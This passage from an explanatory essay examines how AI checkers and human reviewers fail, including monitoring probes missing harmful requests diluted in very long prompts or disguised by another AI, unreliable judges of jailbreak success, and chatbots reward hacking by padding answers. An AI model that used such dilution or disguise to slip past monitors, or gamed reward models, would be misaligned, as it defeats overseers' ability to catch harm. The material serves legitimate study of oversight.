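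The training seems to have made the checker worse at spotting gaming, but the false alarm rates make this less certain. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger model, Qwen3-8B, and published its detection and false alarm rates.

| Qwen3-8B on specification gaming in code | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Accuracy with equal numbers of good and bad cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.433 | 0.466 | 55% |
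| After training on the full set | 0.779 | 0.007 | 61% |

Before training, the model flagged 57% of the gaming solutions and 47% of the good ones, so it could hardly tell them apart. Afterwards it flagged 22% of the gaming solutions and under 1% of the good ones. It missed far more gaming, but its accuracy on an equal mix rose slightly. Much of the increase in misses therefore seems to come from the model flagging less of everything of this kind, and a lower threshold might catch some of the missed cases. The smaller model's false alarms also fell overall after full training, so its rise from 0.49 to 0.70 may have a similar explanation.

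An organisation that accepts the checker's verdicts unadjusted would still miss more than three quarters of the gaming. It might not suspect this, because there would be almost no false alarms and the checker would do very well on the kinds of misbehaviour it was trained on.

Training can also make a checker raise too many false alarms. When Yang and colleagues trained the smaller model on sycophantic answers to questions, it missed little in almost every category, but its false alarm rates were between 0.64 and 0.93, meaning it also flagged most of the good work. Across the 22 untuned models they tested, lower miss rates also tended to go with more false alarms (a correlation of −0.54).

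### Probes in production

Google DeepMind's work on Gemini shows that an ordinary change, such as longer prompts, can cause a checker that works well on short ones to fail. The checkers were probes, which take very little computation to run because they use activations that the chatbot computes anyway. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes mostly on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They then tested the probes on prompts of hundreds of thousands of *tokens*, the word fragments that a language model processes.

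The simplest probe gives each token a score and averages the scores. Suppose each token of a harmful request scores +10 and each ordinary token scores −1. If a prompt has 50 harmful tokens and 50 ordinary ones, the average is 4.5, and the probe flags it. If the same 50 harmful tokens sit among 900,000 ordinary ones, the average is about −1, and the probe passes the prompt with confidence. Averaging worked on short prompts, so testing on them would not have revealed the problem.

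The table gives the miss rates for harmful requests in short and long prompts, and for attacks that another AI system disguised. It also gives the false positive rate on ordinary long prompts.

| Checker | Missed, short | Missed, long | False positives, long | Missed, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages all tokens | 14% | 99% | 0.5% | 48% |
| Attention probe (gives some tokens more weight) | 10% | 88% | 0.0% | 43% |
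| Attention probe trained on long prompts too | 9% | 1% | 1.2% | 36% |
| Probe that averages within short windows | 9% | 3% | 1.2% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 9% | 6% | 0.7% | 21% |

Using only the highest-scoring token avoids the dilution but makes false alarms more likely on long prompts. Suppose one ordinary token in a million gets a very high score by chance. A 100-token prompt will almost never contain one, but a 900,000-token prompt has about a 59% chance of containing at least one, if the errors are independent. Kramár and colleagues' probes that used maximums caught nearly all the harmful long prompts, but one version also flagged 82% of the ordinary ones.

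The developers selected a design that averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It handled long prompts without training on any. Training an attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but made training 22 times as expensive. So the developers could fix the problem with long prompts once they knew about it. Disguised attacks were harder to handle, and no checker in the table caught more than 79% of them.

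Kramár and colleagues also tried a cascade, in which a probe classifies the clear cases and a language model classifies the rest. Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than either checker alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. The cascade has the same weakness as filtering for a human reviewer, since a prompt that the probe confidently passes never reaches the language model. The findings informed the probes Google has since deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini.

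### Trying until the check agrees

So far the cases have not depended on the checker's verdicts. That changes when someone makes many attempts and keeps the ones that get a particular verdict. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a chatbot will produce harmful answers, and uses an LLM judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. She collects 500 answers and counts the chatbot as broken if the judge flags any of them. If all 500 answers are harmless and the judge's errors are independent, then

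chance of at least one false positive = 1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99.3%

The judge may have looked excellent in validation, because on a test of 100 harmless answers it would have had a 37% chance of producing no false positives.

Real errors aren't fully independent. If the judge misjudges every answer to 1% of the questions and is always right about the rest, asking one randomly chosen question 500 times still gives a 1% chance of a false positive. But a search that uses the judge's scores to choose its next try may find the judge's mistakes faster than random tries would.

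The same thing happens when the aim is to pass a check. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied AI systems that write programs repeatedly until one passes a set of automatic tests. Let a be the chance that an attempt is correct and m the chance that an incorrect program passes. If every correct program passes, the share of accepted programs that are correct is

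a / (a + (1 − a) × m)

The number of attempts does not appear in this formula, so making more of them does not improve the result. With m at 5%, a model that is right half the time ends up with a correct program 95% of the time, while one that is right 5% of the time does so 51% of the time. Stroebl and colleagues found that m also tended to be higher for weaker models, meaning that more of their wrong programs passed. When they included a penalty for wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

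Selecting answers by score can also favour unfamiliar material. Suppose a reward model's score is an answer's true quality plus an error, where the two are independent and each follows a bell curve centred on zero. Quality has a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 1 on familiar answers and 3 on unfamiliar ones, and 1% of answers are unfamiliar. About 0.2% of familiar answers then score above 4, compared with about 10% of unfamiliar ones. If a developer keeps only the answers that score above 4, about 31% of them will be unfamiliar, and their high scores will mostly be error. This happens because the reward model is less accurate on unfamiliar answers, even though it doesn't overrate them on average.

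Developers who train a chatbot against a reward model apply this kind of selection repeatedly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes how a chatbot often pads its answers with repeated statements, elaborate formatting and empty phrases when the reward model gives longer answers higher scores. The chatbot's scores rise, although its answers are no more helpful or accurate. The reward model is then scoring answers unlike those it was trained on, and the result is usually called *reward hacking*.

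### How bad are the judges of attacks?

Researchers who test a chatbot's defences often rely on LLM judges to decide which attacks succeeded. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) argues that these judges do only slightly better than chance at this task, though part of that result comes from the paper's choice of cases.

They took 100 harmful requests from a standard benchmark, used five attack methods to put them to four chatbots, and had people label 6,642 of the outputs. The labellers used a five-point scale and counted an output as harmful if it at least partly complied with the request, even if its instructions would not have worked. They labelled 1,437 outputs harmful and 5,205 harmless. A manual review of 90 labelling assignments found 95% agreement on whether an output was harmful.

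These outputs differ in three ways from the material on which developers usually validate judges. Attacks can distort a chatbot's text (attack shift). A judge validated on one chatbot's outputs may have to assess another's (model shift). And some subjects are harder to judge than others; subtle propaganda, for example, is harder than explicit violence (data shift). The paper also cites Liu and colleagues, who found that guard models tend to be overconfident, especially on jailbreaks and on responses from other models.

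For the main comparison, the researchers tested four other judges on 2,746 outputs, the number left after balancing harmful and harmless ones. When the requests were undisguised, one judge correctly classified 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's outputs and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. The researchers also measured *AUROC*, the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen harmful output higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. One judge's AUROC on the Llama outputs ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack.

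But people only labelled outputs that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful, because most attempts fail and labelling thousands of plain refusals would have used up the researchers' budget. The labelled set was also balanced, so a judge that always answers "harmful" scores exactly 50%. Because of the filtering, a good judge can score 50% too. Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs are harmful, and the first judge flags 95 of those and 5% of the 9,900 harmless ones. A second judge that gives identical verdicts is right on 95% of all the outputs. People then label the 590 flagged outputs, and the researchers keep 95 harmful and 95 harmless ones. The second judge calls all 190 harmful and scores 50%.

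Nobody labelled the outputs that StrongREJECT passed, so its recall and the judges' overall accuracy are unknown. The study therefore doesn't show that LLM judges perform at chance level across all outputs.

Balancing can't explain the low AUROC figures, since AUROC doesn't depend on the share of harmful cases or on the threshold. The selection did remove the easiest harmless outputs, and keeping them would have raised the figures. But the remaining cases determine whether an attack counts as a success, and the judges performed close to chance on them. Some of the disagreement may also come from judges applying a different definition of harm from the labellers'.

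StrongREJECT flagged 6,642 outputs, and people judged 1,437 of them to be harmful, a precision of 22%. As with the sepsis alert, precision depends on how common bad cases are, so even a good judge can have precision this low when few outputs are harmful. Still, a report that counts each flag as a successful attack would be wrong about most of them.

The researchers corrected the reported success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision. In the example they highlight, the Best-of-N attack had the highest reported rate but the lowest corrected rate. It makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, giving the judge many chances to make a false positive. The correction is rough, though. If the precision is 20% and the judge has flagged one output, the chance of a real success is 20%. If it has flagged ten outputs for the same request and its errors are independent, the chance that at least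 one is really harmful is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. Multiplying by precision would therefore understate the success of an attack that produces many flagged outputs per request. The paper recommends collecting several flagged outputs per request instead of stopping at the first.

The researchers also tested whether agreement among the judges is a sign that they are right. They measured agreement as 1 − H(p), where p is the share of judges that call an output harmful and H is the binary entropy, which measures how evenly the votes divide. A unanimous panel scores 1, an even split 0, and a three-to-one vote about 0.19. On several of the 100 requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously but consistently contradicted the human labels. In a separate test, three of the judges were each right only 17% to 30% of the time when all the other judges were wrong about an output, compared with 51% to 59% overall.

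The way the outputs were selected probably also contributes to this result. StrongREJECT had already flagged every output in the set as harmful, and other judges that react to the same features would also mislabel the harmless ones. But a developer who uses a second judge to confirm the first one's flags is selecting outputs in the same way, so the second judge's agreement may add very little evidence.

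## Does adding more AI reviewers help?

An organisation that doubts its AI checker can add more checkers and pass a case only if none of them flags it. Suppose three checkers each miss 20% of bad cases. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss a given bad case is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If they all miss the same cases, the two extra checkers catch nothing new and the miss rate stays at 20%.

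Letting any one checker flag a case also adds false alarms. If three independent checkers each wrongly flag 10% of good cases, together they wrongly flag 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. A majority vote would wrongly flag only 2.8%, but it would miss 10.4% of the bad cases. According to the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785, the accuracy of a majority vote approaches 100% as the panel grows, if the voters err independently and are each right more than half the time.

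Checkers' errors usually fall between independent and identical. Suppose 10% of bad cases are of an unfamiliar kind that all three checkers miss, and each checker independently misses one in nine of the rest. Each checker still misses 20% overall, but all three miss 10.1% of bad cases, and a hundred such checkers would still all miss 10%. If the organisation validates the panel only on familiar cases, it will measure a joint miss rate of 0.14%.

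Developers often judge a panel of AI reviewers by how correlated the errors are between each pair of members. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that these correlations don't determine how often all the members fail together. For example, if three checkers each miss 20% of bad cases and no two of them have correlated errors, the share of bad cases that all three miss could be anywhere from 0% to 4%. Chen also tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), about two and a half times the rate predicted from the pairwise correlations. Seventeen is a small number, though, and a mistake in the answer key could make every model look wrong.

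### Are errors more alike on unfamiliar cases?

AI reviewers are plausibly more likely to share mistakes on unfamiliar cases than on routine ones. Large language models learn from much of the same public text, by similar methods. Where they have plenty of relevant examples, those examples largely determine the answer, and the remaining mistakes may differ from model to model. Where they lack examples, they rely on whatever else they have learned, and models that have learned the same shortcut will make the same mistake.

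But a lack of examples could also make errors less alike. D'Amour and colleagues' image classifiers differed more on pixelated images than on ordinary ones, despite having the same training data. Which effect is larger presumably depends on whether the data contain a misleading cue that all the models learn.

The evidence so far is indirect. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that models' mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, but hard questions aren't always unfamiliar. *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026) found that severely conflicting instructions increased joint failure about fourfold, but it did not show how common such conflicts are in practice. Neither study compares the same checkers on familiar and unfamiliar cases, so the idea remains a hypothesis.

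### How often do models err together?

There is good evidence that models share mistakes on ordinary test questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more on their mistakes. More accurate models also agreed more, even when their makers and architectures differed.

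This measure needs some care when applied to checkers. Two checkers that are both wrong about a yes-or-no question always give the same wrong answer, so what matters is how often they are wrong about the same cases. Goel and colleagues' measure covers this. It compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree if their errors were independent:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

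Two checkers that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of yes-or-no cases by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they agree on 91%, they exceed chance by 9 percentage points out of a possible 18, so their similarity is 0.5. Across 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that similarity between models from different developers rose with the models' accuracy.

They also found that LLM judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, the smaller Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. If a model is grading its own answers, replacing it with a similar model may therefore remove only part of the bias.

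Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out how many independent votes a panel is worth. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, their average vote is only as precise as that of

n = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

independent judges. Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families and had an average correlation of 0.39, so they were worth about 2.2 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never take the figure above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

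The judges had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Kohli used 1,000 items, each answered by 100 people, and treated the majority answer as correct. The panel was right 72.0% of the time. Its best member scored 71.8% and its average member 67.5%, so a panel still helps someone who doesn't know which judge is best. If the judges' errors had been independent, the panel would have scored about 94%. All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. The judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* also sometimes agreed on a wrong verdict.

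A third of the items came from the group on which people disagreed most, so some of these errors are defensible answers to ambiguous questions. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes. By the same formula, ten human answers were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, depending on the dataset.

Asking one model several times tends to add even less. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, audited eight judges on tasks that included 419 deliberately tricky comparisons of answers. On these comparisons, a judge's errors across repeated samples correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax judges. Using the majority of five votes instead of a single vote raised the smallest Qwen3 judge's accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%.

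That gain is a poor test of juries, because a judge that is right less than half the time should get worse when independent votes are combined, falling to about 43%. The predictions for all the repeated-sample juries are more informative. On the tricky comparisons, predictions that assumed independence were typically off by 7.8 percentage points, while those that used the measured correlation were off by 0.8. Juries of different models also did worse than predicted for independent votes.

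Models may fail together because some questions are hard for all of them. Kohli estimated difficulty from how much people disagreed and found that it explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall. Zinner estimated difficulty from the models' own answers and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Across 27,842 questions, the models' median agreement beyond chance was 0.50, but the median correlation left after adjusting for difficulty was −0.02.

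These results are compatible, because a question that most models but few people get wrong counts as difficult by Zinner's method and not by Kohli's. Which label is right doesn't matter to an organisation that relies on the panel, since the bad case gets through either way.

### Eight AI reviewers for each conference paper

*Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Wei et al., 2026) compared human peer reviewers with panels of up to eight AI models from different families, using 1,404 papers submitted to six machine learning conferences between 2021 and 2025. Individual models' scores agreed with human reviewers' scores as well as other humans' scores did. But eight models together predicted human scores only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers would. The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as the human reviewers' errors.

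Letting the models read the authors' replies and discuss the papers did not help. Their scores moved together, and the shared errors persisted. The researchers tried six remedies, including using more diverse models, pointing out missed weaknesses and discouraging conformity. None both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores.

Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) also describes a part of the study where nine models each acted as the final decision-maker. All nine disagreed with the conference's actual decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read human reviews. The human reviews had an advantage because the conference had used them to make its decision.

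The study measures agreement with human reviewers, which is different from being right. If all eight models correctly spotted a flaw that the human reviewers overlooked, their low scores would count as a shared error. Human verdicts are also noisy. In experiments at NeurIPS in 2014 and 2021, two committees independently reviewed the same papers, and each time one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI reviews better than those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. This doesn't contradict Wei and colleagues' finding about correlation, because reviews that are each excellent can still share blind spots.

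Wei and colleagues also report that all eight models together missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers raised. On its own, this is weak evidence against AI panels, because human reviewers miss most of each other's points too. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) found that one human reviewer raised about 26% of another's criticisms.

Authors can also exploit weaknesses that AI reviewers share. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* reports that having a language model rewrite a paper's style, without changing its science, significantly raised its scores from different AI reviewers.

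### Which differences between reviewers help?

A checker from another model family can be a real improvement. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 models solve problems and check solutions across nine benchmarks. They measured the gain from a checker as the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. If a model solves 60% of problems and 75% of the answers the checker accepts are correct, the gain is 15 percentage points.

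Gains were largest when the checker came from a different model family and smallest when a model checked its own work. They also shrank as the two models' answers became more alike. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept those from other families. Mathematical and logical tasks benefited most. Chen similarly found that a diverse panel beat repeated answers from one model when the models were of similar quality, although combining models rarely beat the best single one.

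Coming from different companies is only a rough sign that two models make different errors. In Kohli's panel, each of the three pairs with the most similar errors consisted of models from different companies. Keeping only the best judge from each model family reduced the panel's value from 2.2 votes to 1.9.

Human and AI reviewers seem to differ in more useful ways. Kim, Yoon and colleagues asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The AI reviewers could open the papers' supplementary files and code, run programs and search the web. About 26% of their criticisms matched nothing a human reviewer had raised, and the scientists judged 82% of these correct. Adding an AI reviewer to a human panel would therefore add valid points, along with some false ones.

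A second AI reviewer would add fewer new criticisms than a second human reviewer. When the researchers paired each criticism from one AI reviewer with each from another, 21% of the pairs made the same point, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. Part of this gap arises because the AI reviews were shorter, with at most five criticisms, while the human reviews averaged about nine. Two identical lists of five different criticisms match on 5 of 25 pairs, or 20%, while two identical lists of nine match on 9 of 81, or 11%. Even so, the AI reviewers' 21% is about what two identical lists of five would give.

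Sometimes a different method of checking helps more than another AI reviewer. *PaperAnchor* (2026) changed five numbers in a paper's text so that they contradicted the rest of the paper. More than nine in ten AI reviews quoted at least one of the wrong numbers, but the reviewers barely lowered their scores. More reviewers of this kind would probably quote the wrong numbers too. A program that recalculates the numbers from the data can catch the errors.

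Giving checkers different inputs may also help. In *When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake* (2026), Zinner asked eight AI systems to repair corrupted records. The systems failed about 60% of the time on average, whether they all received the same corrupted version of a record or separately drawn ones. But all eight failed on the same record in 7.0% of cases when they shared a version and in 4.6% when they didn't. The study did not meet its own criteria for confirming the effect, so this result is only suggestive.

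A reviewer with information the others lack can settle cases that they couldn't, however many of them there were. If two patients have identical readings, any sepsis alert that receives only those readings will treat both patients the same way, no matter who built it. A doctor who knows the patients may be able to tell them apart. A reviewer with different training can help in this way only if that training covers the unfamiliar case.

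## What does a long run of correct advice do to a human reviewer?

A person who has information that the AI checkers lack can catch a case that all of them miss. But by the time such a case arrives, the reviewer may have spent months agreeing with a checker that was nearly always right. That experience can make the reviewer trust the checker more, search less, become less aware of the situation it monitors, and lose skill.

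Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described most of these problems in the operators of industrial plants. Engineers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate, then leave a person to watch the machinery and take over when something goes wrong. The person therefore has to handle the hardest situations with the least practice. Bainbridge relied on earlier studies, not an experiment of her own. She cited vigilance research showing that even highly motivated people cannot pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. She added that operators won't monitor a system effectively if it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

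### Trust built by past accuracy

Trusting an accurate checker is usually sensible. Suppose a doctor is right about 95% of routine patients, a sepsis alert is right about 99%, and their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the alert is right 84% of the time, so the doctor should usually defer to it. Now suppose that for an unfamiliar kind of patient, the doctor is right 80% of the time and the alert 40%. When they disagree, the alert is now right only 14% of the time. A doctor who learned to defer from a thousand routine patients will defer here when she shouldn't, because she had no reason to learn otherwise from her routine work.

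Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, provided the first experimental evidence that people become worse at catching automation's failures when its reliability is constant. Forty people each spent four 30-minute sessions in a simple flight simulation. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for malfunctions, some of which it missed. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse than the others at detecting the malfunctions it missed.

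Since the constant group included people whose automation was constantly poor, the steadiness of the automation may matter as well as its accuracy. The effect also depended on having other work to do, because people who only had to monitor detected failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied. Most reviewers are probably closer to the busy condition, since they have a queue to get through. The sessions were short, though, so the experiment shows that complacency can develop within minutes but not what happens over months.

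In the best-known experiment on medical images, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images that helps doctors decide what to do next. With each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen it. The suggestions were correct for all of the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

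| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the advice was right | Correct ratings when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Even they gave the wrong rating more often than not when the advice was wrong. Experience still helped. When the suggested category was too high, the inexperienced radiologists followed it most, with an average bias score of 4.0, compared with 1.2 for the very experienced. Radiologists also spent less time on each mammogram as the experiment went on.

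The gap between scores on mammograms with right and wrong advice may reflect both help from the right advice and harm from the wrong advice. The two effects can't be separated because, as Diagnostic Imaging notes, the researchers did not measure how the radiologists performed without AI. If the inexperienced group would have scored 60% unaided, for example, then correct advice raised their score by about 20 points and wrong advice lowered it by about 40. Every group also saw ten correct suggestions at the start, so the experiment shows that wrong advice misleads radiologists who have just seen good advice, but not how much the good advice contributed to their errors.

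The study also doesn't test unfamiliar cases. The mammograms were ordinary ones with standard ratings, so the radiologists had the training to judge them, and only the advice was unusual. The advice was wrong for 30% of the later mammograms, a much higher rate than in systems in clinical use. A reviewer in practice might see hundreds of correct verdicts between errors, which could make them more trusting, or more surprised by an error if they notice one.

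*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) did include a comparison without AI. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. In three sessions they saw sham AI results, which were wrong for 12 X-rays. The researchers varied whether the radiologists believed the hospital would keep the AI's result on file, and whether a box marked the suspicious area.

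| Session | Cancers missed when the AI wrongly said "normal" | Needless follow-ups when the AI wrongly said "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept on file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with a box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The same radiologists missed far more of the same cancers after the AI had called the X-rays normal. The box was associated with fewer missed cancers, and deleting the AI's result was associated with fewer needless follow-ups. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that radiologists are less willing to disagree with an AI when the disagreement is recorded.

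The evidence for these remedies is thin, however. The analysis covers only five radiologists, because a sixth partly saw through the cover story. Only four X-rays had a cancer that the AI missed, so each session had just 20 readings of such X-rays. The box's apparent effect on needless follow-ups could easily be chance (p = 0.19), as could the effect of deletion on missed cancers (p = 0.13). The session with the box always came last, so familiarity with the images may explain some of its benefit. The AI drew a box only when it reported something abnormal, so there was no box on the cancers it missed. The researchers think the boxes on other images may have left radiologists more attention for the unmarked ones.

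Dratsch, who led the mammogram experiment, proposes other safeguards in the press release, such as showing the AI's confidence, teaching users how it reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. Displayed confidence may help little on unfamiliar cases, where a checker can be confident and wrong.

Sánchez's October 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, still classes the finding of Dratsch and colleagues as a signal from a single experiment. The closest thing to a replication in the review is an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. On cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (recall) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers also looked at these cancers less. This supports the finding and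 suggests that a missing flag changes where people look as well as what they decide. But the study was small and deliberately included many AI errors.

Warning people about automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, concludes that experts are susceptible too and that neither training nor instructions prevent it. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received some deliberately wrong suggestions from a language model still reasoned less accurately than those who received unmodified ones. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the effect without removing it. In another experiment in the review, wrong advice did about as much damage when physicians believed it came from a human expert. Automation bias may therefore be partly an ordinary tendency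 to take advice from a source that seems competent.

AI advice can still improve results on average, even if it makes reviewers much worse on the few cases where it is wrong. Sánchez also reports on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported breast screening or to the standard reading by two radiologists. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, and the rate of cancers that surfaced between screening rounds was no worse. As with a checker's own accuracy, the average result could change if unfamiliar cases became common.

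### Less searching when bad cases are rare

Even without advice, a reviewer can miss things because there is usually nothing to find. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), using images somewhat like airport baggage scans. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. Wolfe and colleagues proposed that each correct "nothing there" encourages people to end the next search a little sooner, until they stop before they would have found the target.

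An accurate AI checker can create these conditions. Of the patients passed by the sepsis alert in the first section, 1.2% had sepsis. If the hospital raises the alert's recall from 80% to 98% and the false positive rate stays the same, that share falls to about 0.1%, or one patient in 856. A nurse who reviews the passed patients is then least prepared for the rare patient who has sepsis.

It isn't clear how far the laboratory result carries over to careful professional work. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) had 20 young adults look for tools among other objects in 1,400 images. Half of the participants could press a key to correct their previous answer. Those without that option missed 10% of the tools when half the images contained one and 31% when 2% did. Those with it missed 4% and 10%, a difference that was not statistically significant.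 People had often noticed the tool but had already pressed the wrong key. Fleck and Mitroff pointed out that their participants took under three seconds per image, while radiologists typically take 30 to 90, so the same slips are unlikely to explain missed cancers.

A later experiment in a hospital suggests that radiologists are affected anyway. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in a session where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%.

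Reviewers who miss fewer problems can also raise more false alarms. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) gave radiologists 758 old screening mammograms, half from women who had a cancer diagnosis within two years. These radiologists caught 81% of the cancers but cleared only 67% of the healthy women. The radiologists who originally screened the women had caught 61% and cleared 98%. They probably required stronger evidence before recalling a woman, since nearly all the women they saw were healthy. But they also had access to biopsy history and reported symptoms, which the study's radiologists did not, so the difference in cancer prevalence may not explain the whole gap.

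When the same radiologists read the mammograms again with a commercial AI system, they caught 75% of the cancers and cleared 86% of the healthy women. Both figures moved towards the AI's own because the threshold for its abnormality score was suited to ordinary screening. The radiologists found 16 cancers they had missed before but missed 39 they had previously found. They were most likely to withdraw a correct suspicion when the signs were subtle. The average time for the two readings of each mammogram fell from 21 seconds to 13, although some of that drop may be because the session with AI came second.

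Psychologists still disagree about the cause of the low-prevalence effect. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, analysed 60 people who searched for a letter T among Ls, with a target in either 10% or 50% of the displays. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether participants had been thinking about something else. In the majority of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect. If that holds for professionals, slowing reviewers down would help less than keeping them engaged. But participants reported their own mind wandering, and looking for letters online is very different from reading scans. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls the effect stubborn, although planted test cases are one possible remedy.

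For unfamiliar cases, how often each kind of target appears may matter more than how often targets appear overall. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) used data from a game in which players search for illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. So a reviewer who regularly finds common problems may still overlook a rare one. The players were supposed to look for every item on a list, but no list can include a kind of case that nobody foresaw. A very strange case might still attract attention because it is strange.

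### Loss of situation awareness

*Situation awareness* is a person's up-to-date understanding of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. Bainbridge used the term "working storage" for much the same thing. An operator who controls a plant by hand keeps in mind the latest readings and the predictions and decisions he has already made, which take time to build up. Bainbridge reported that manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing.

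Someone who takes over from an automatic system in an emergency has no such preparation, and must either act on very little information or spend time finding out what is happening. Automatic control can also hide early signs of trouble by compensating for them. If a plant slowly develops a leak, for instance, the controller may pump in more fluid to keep the pressure steady, so the operator sees a normal reading until the controller can no longer keep up.

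The same could happen on a hospital ward. A nurse who has checked a patient's readings every hour knows that his heart rate has risen all night and that he seems more confused than before. A nurse who has relied on an alert that stayed silent may have to work this out from the record after noticing that something is wrong. If the alert can't detect his kind of illness, it won't prompt her to check.

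This loss matters less when each case stands alone. A moderator judging a photograph needs little history, and can look at the whole photograph even if an AI checked the previous thousand. The loss matters more when evidence builds up, as it does in patient monitoring or driving. Bainbridge argues mainly from industrial practice, so her account gives a reason to expect the problem in AI-assisted review but no estimate of its size.

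### Loss of practised skill

People also get worse at tasks they stop doing. Bainbridge noted that physical skills deteriorate without use, especially timing and fine adjustment, and that people retrieve knowledge less efficiently when they rarely need it. A formerly expert operator who has spent years monitoring the automation may therefore perform like a beginner when taking over. The operator also needs more skill than usual at that point, because the automation usually hands over when something is wrong.

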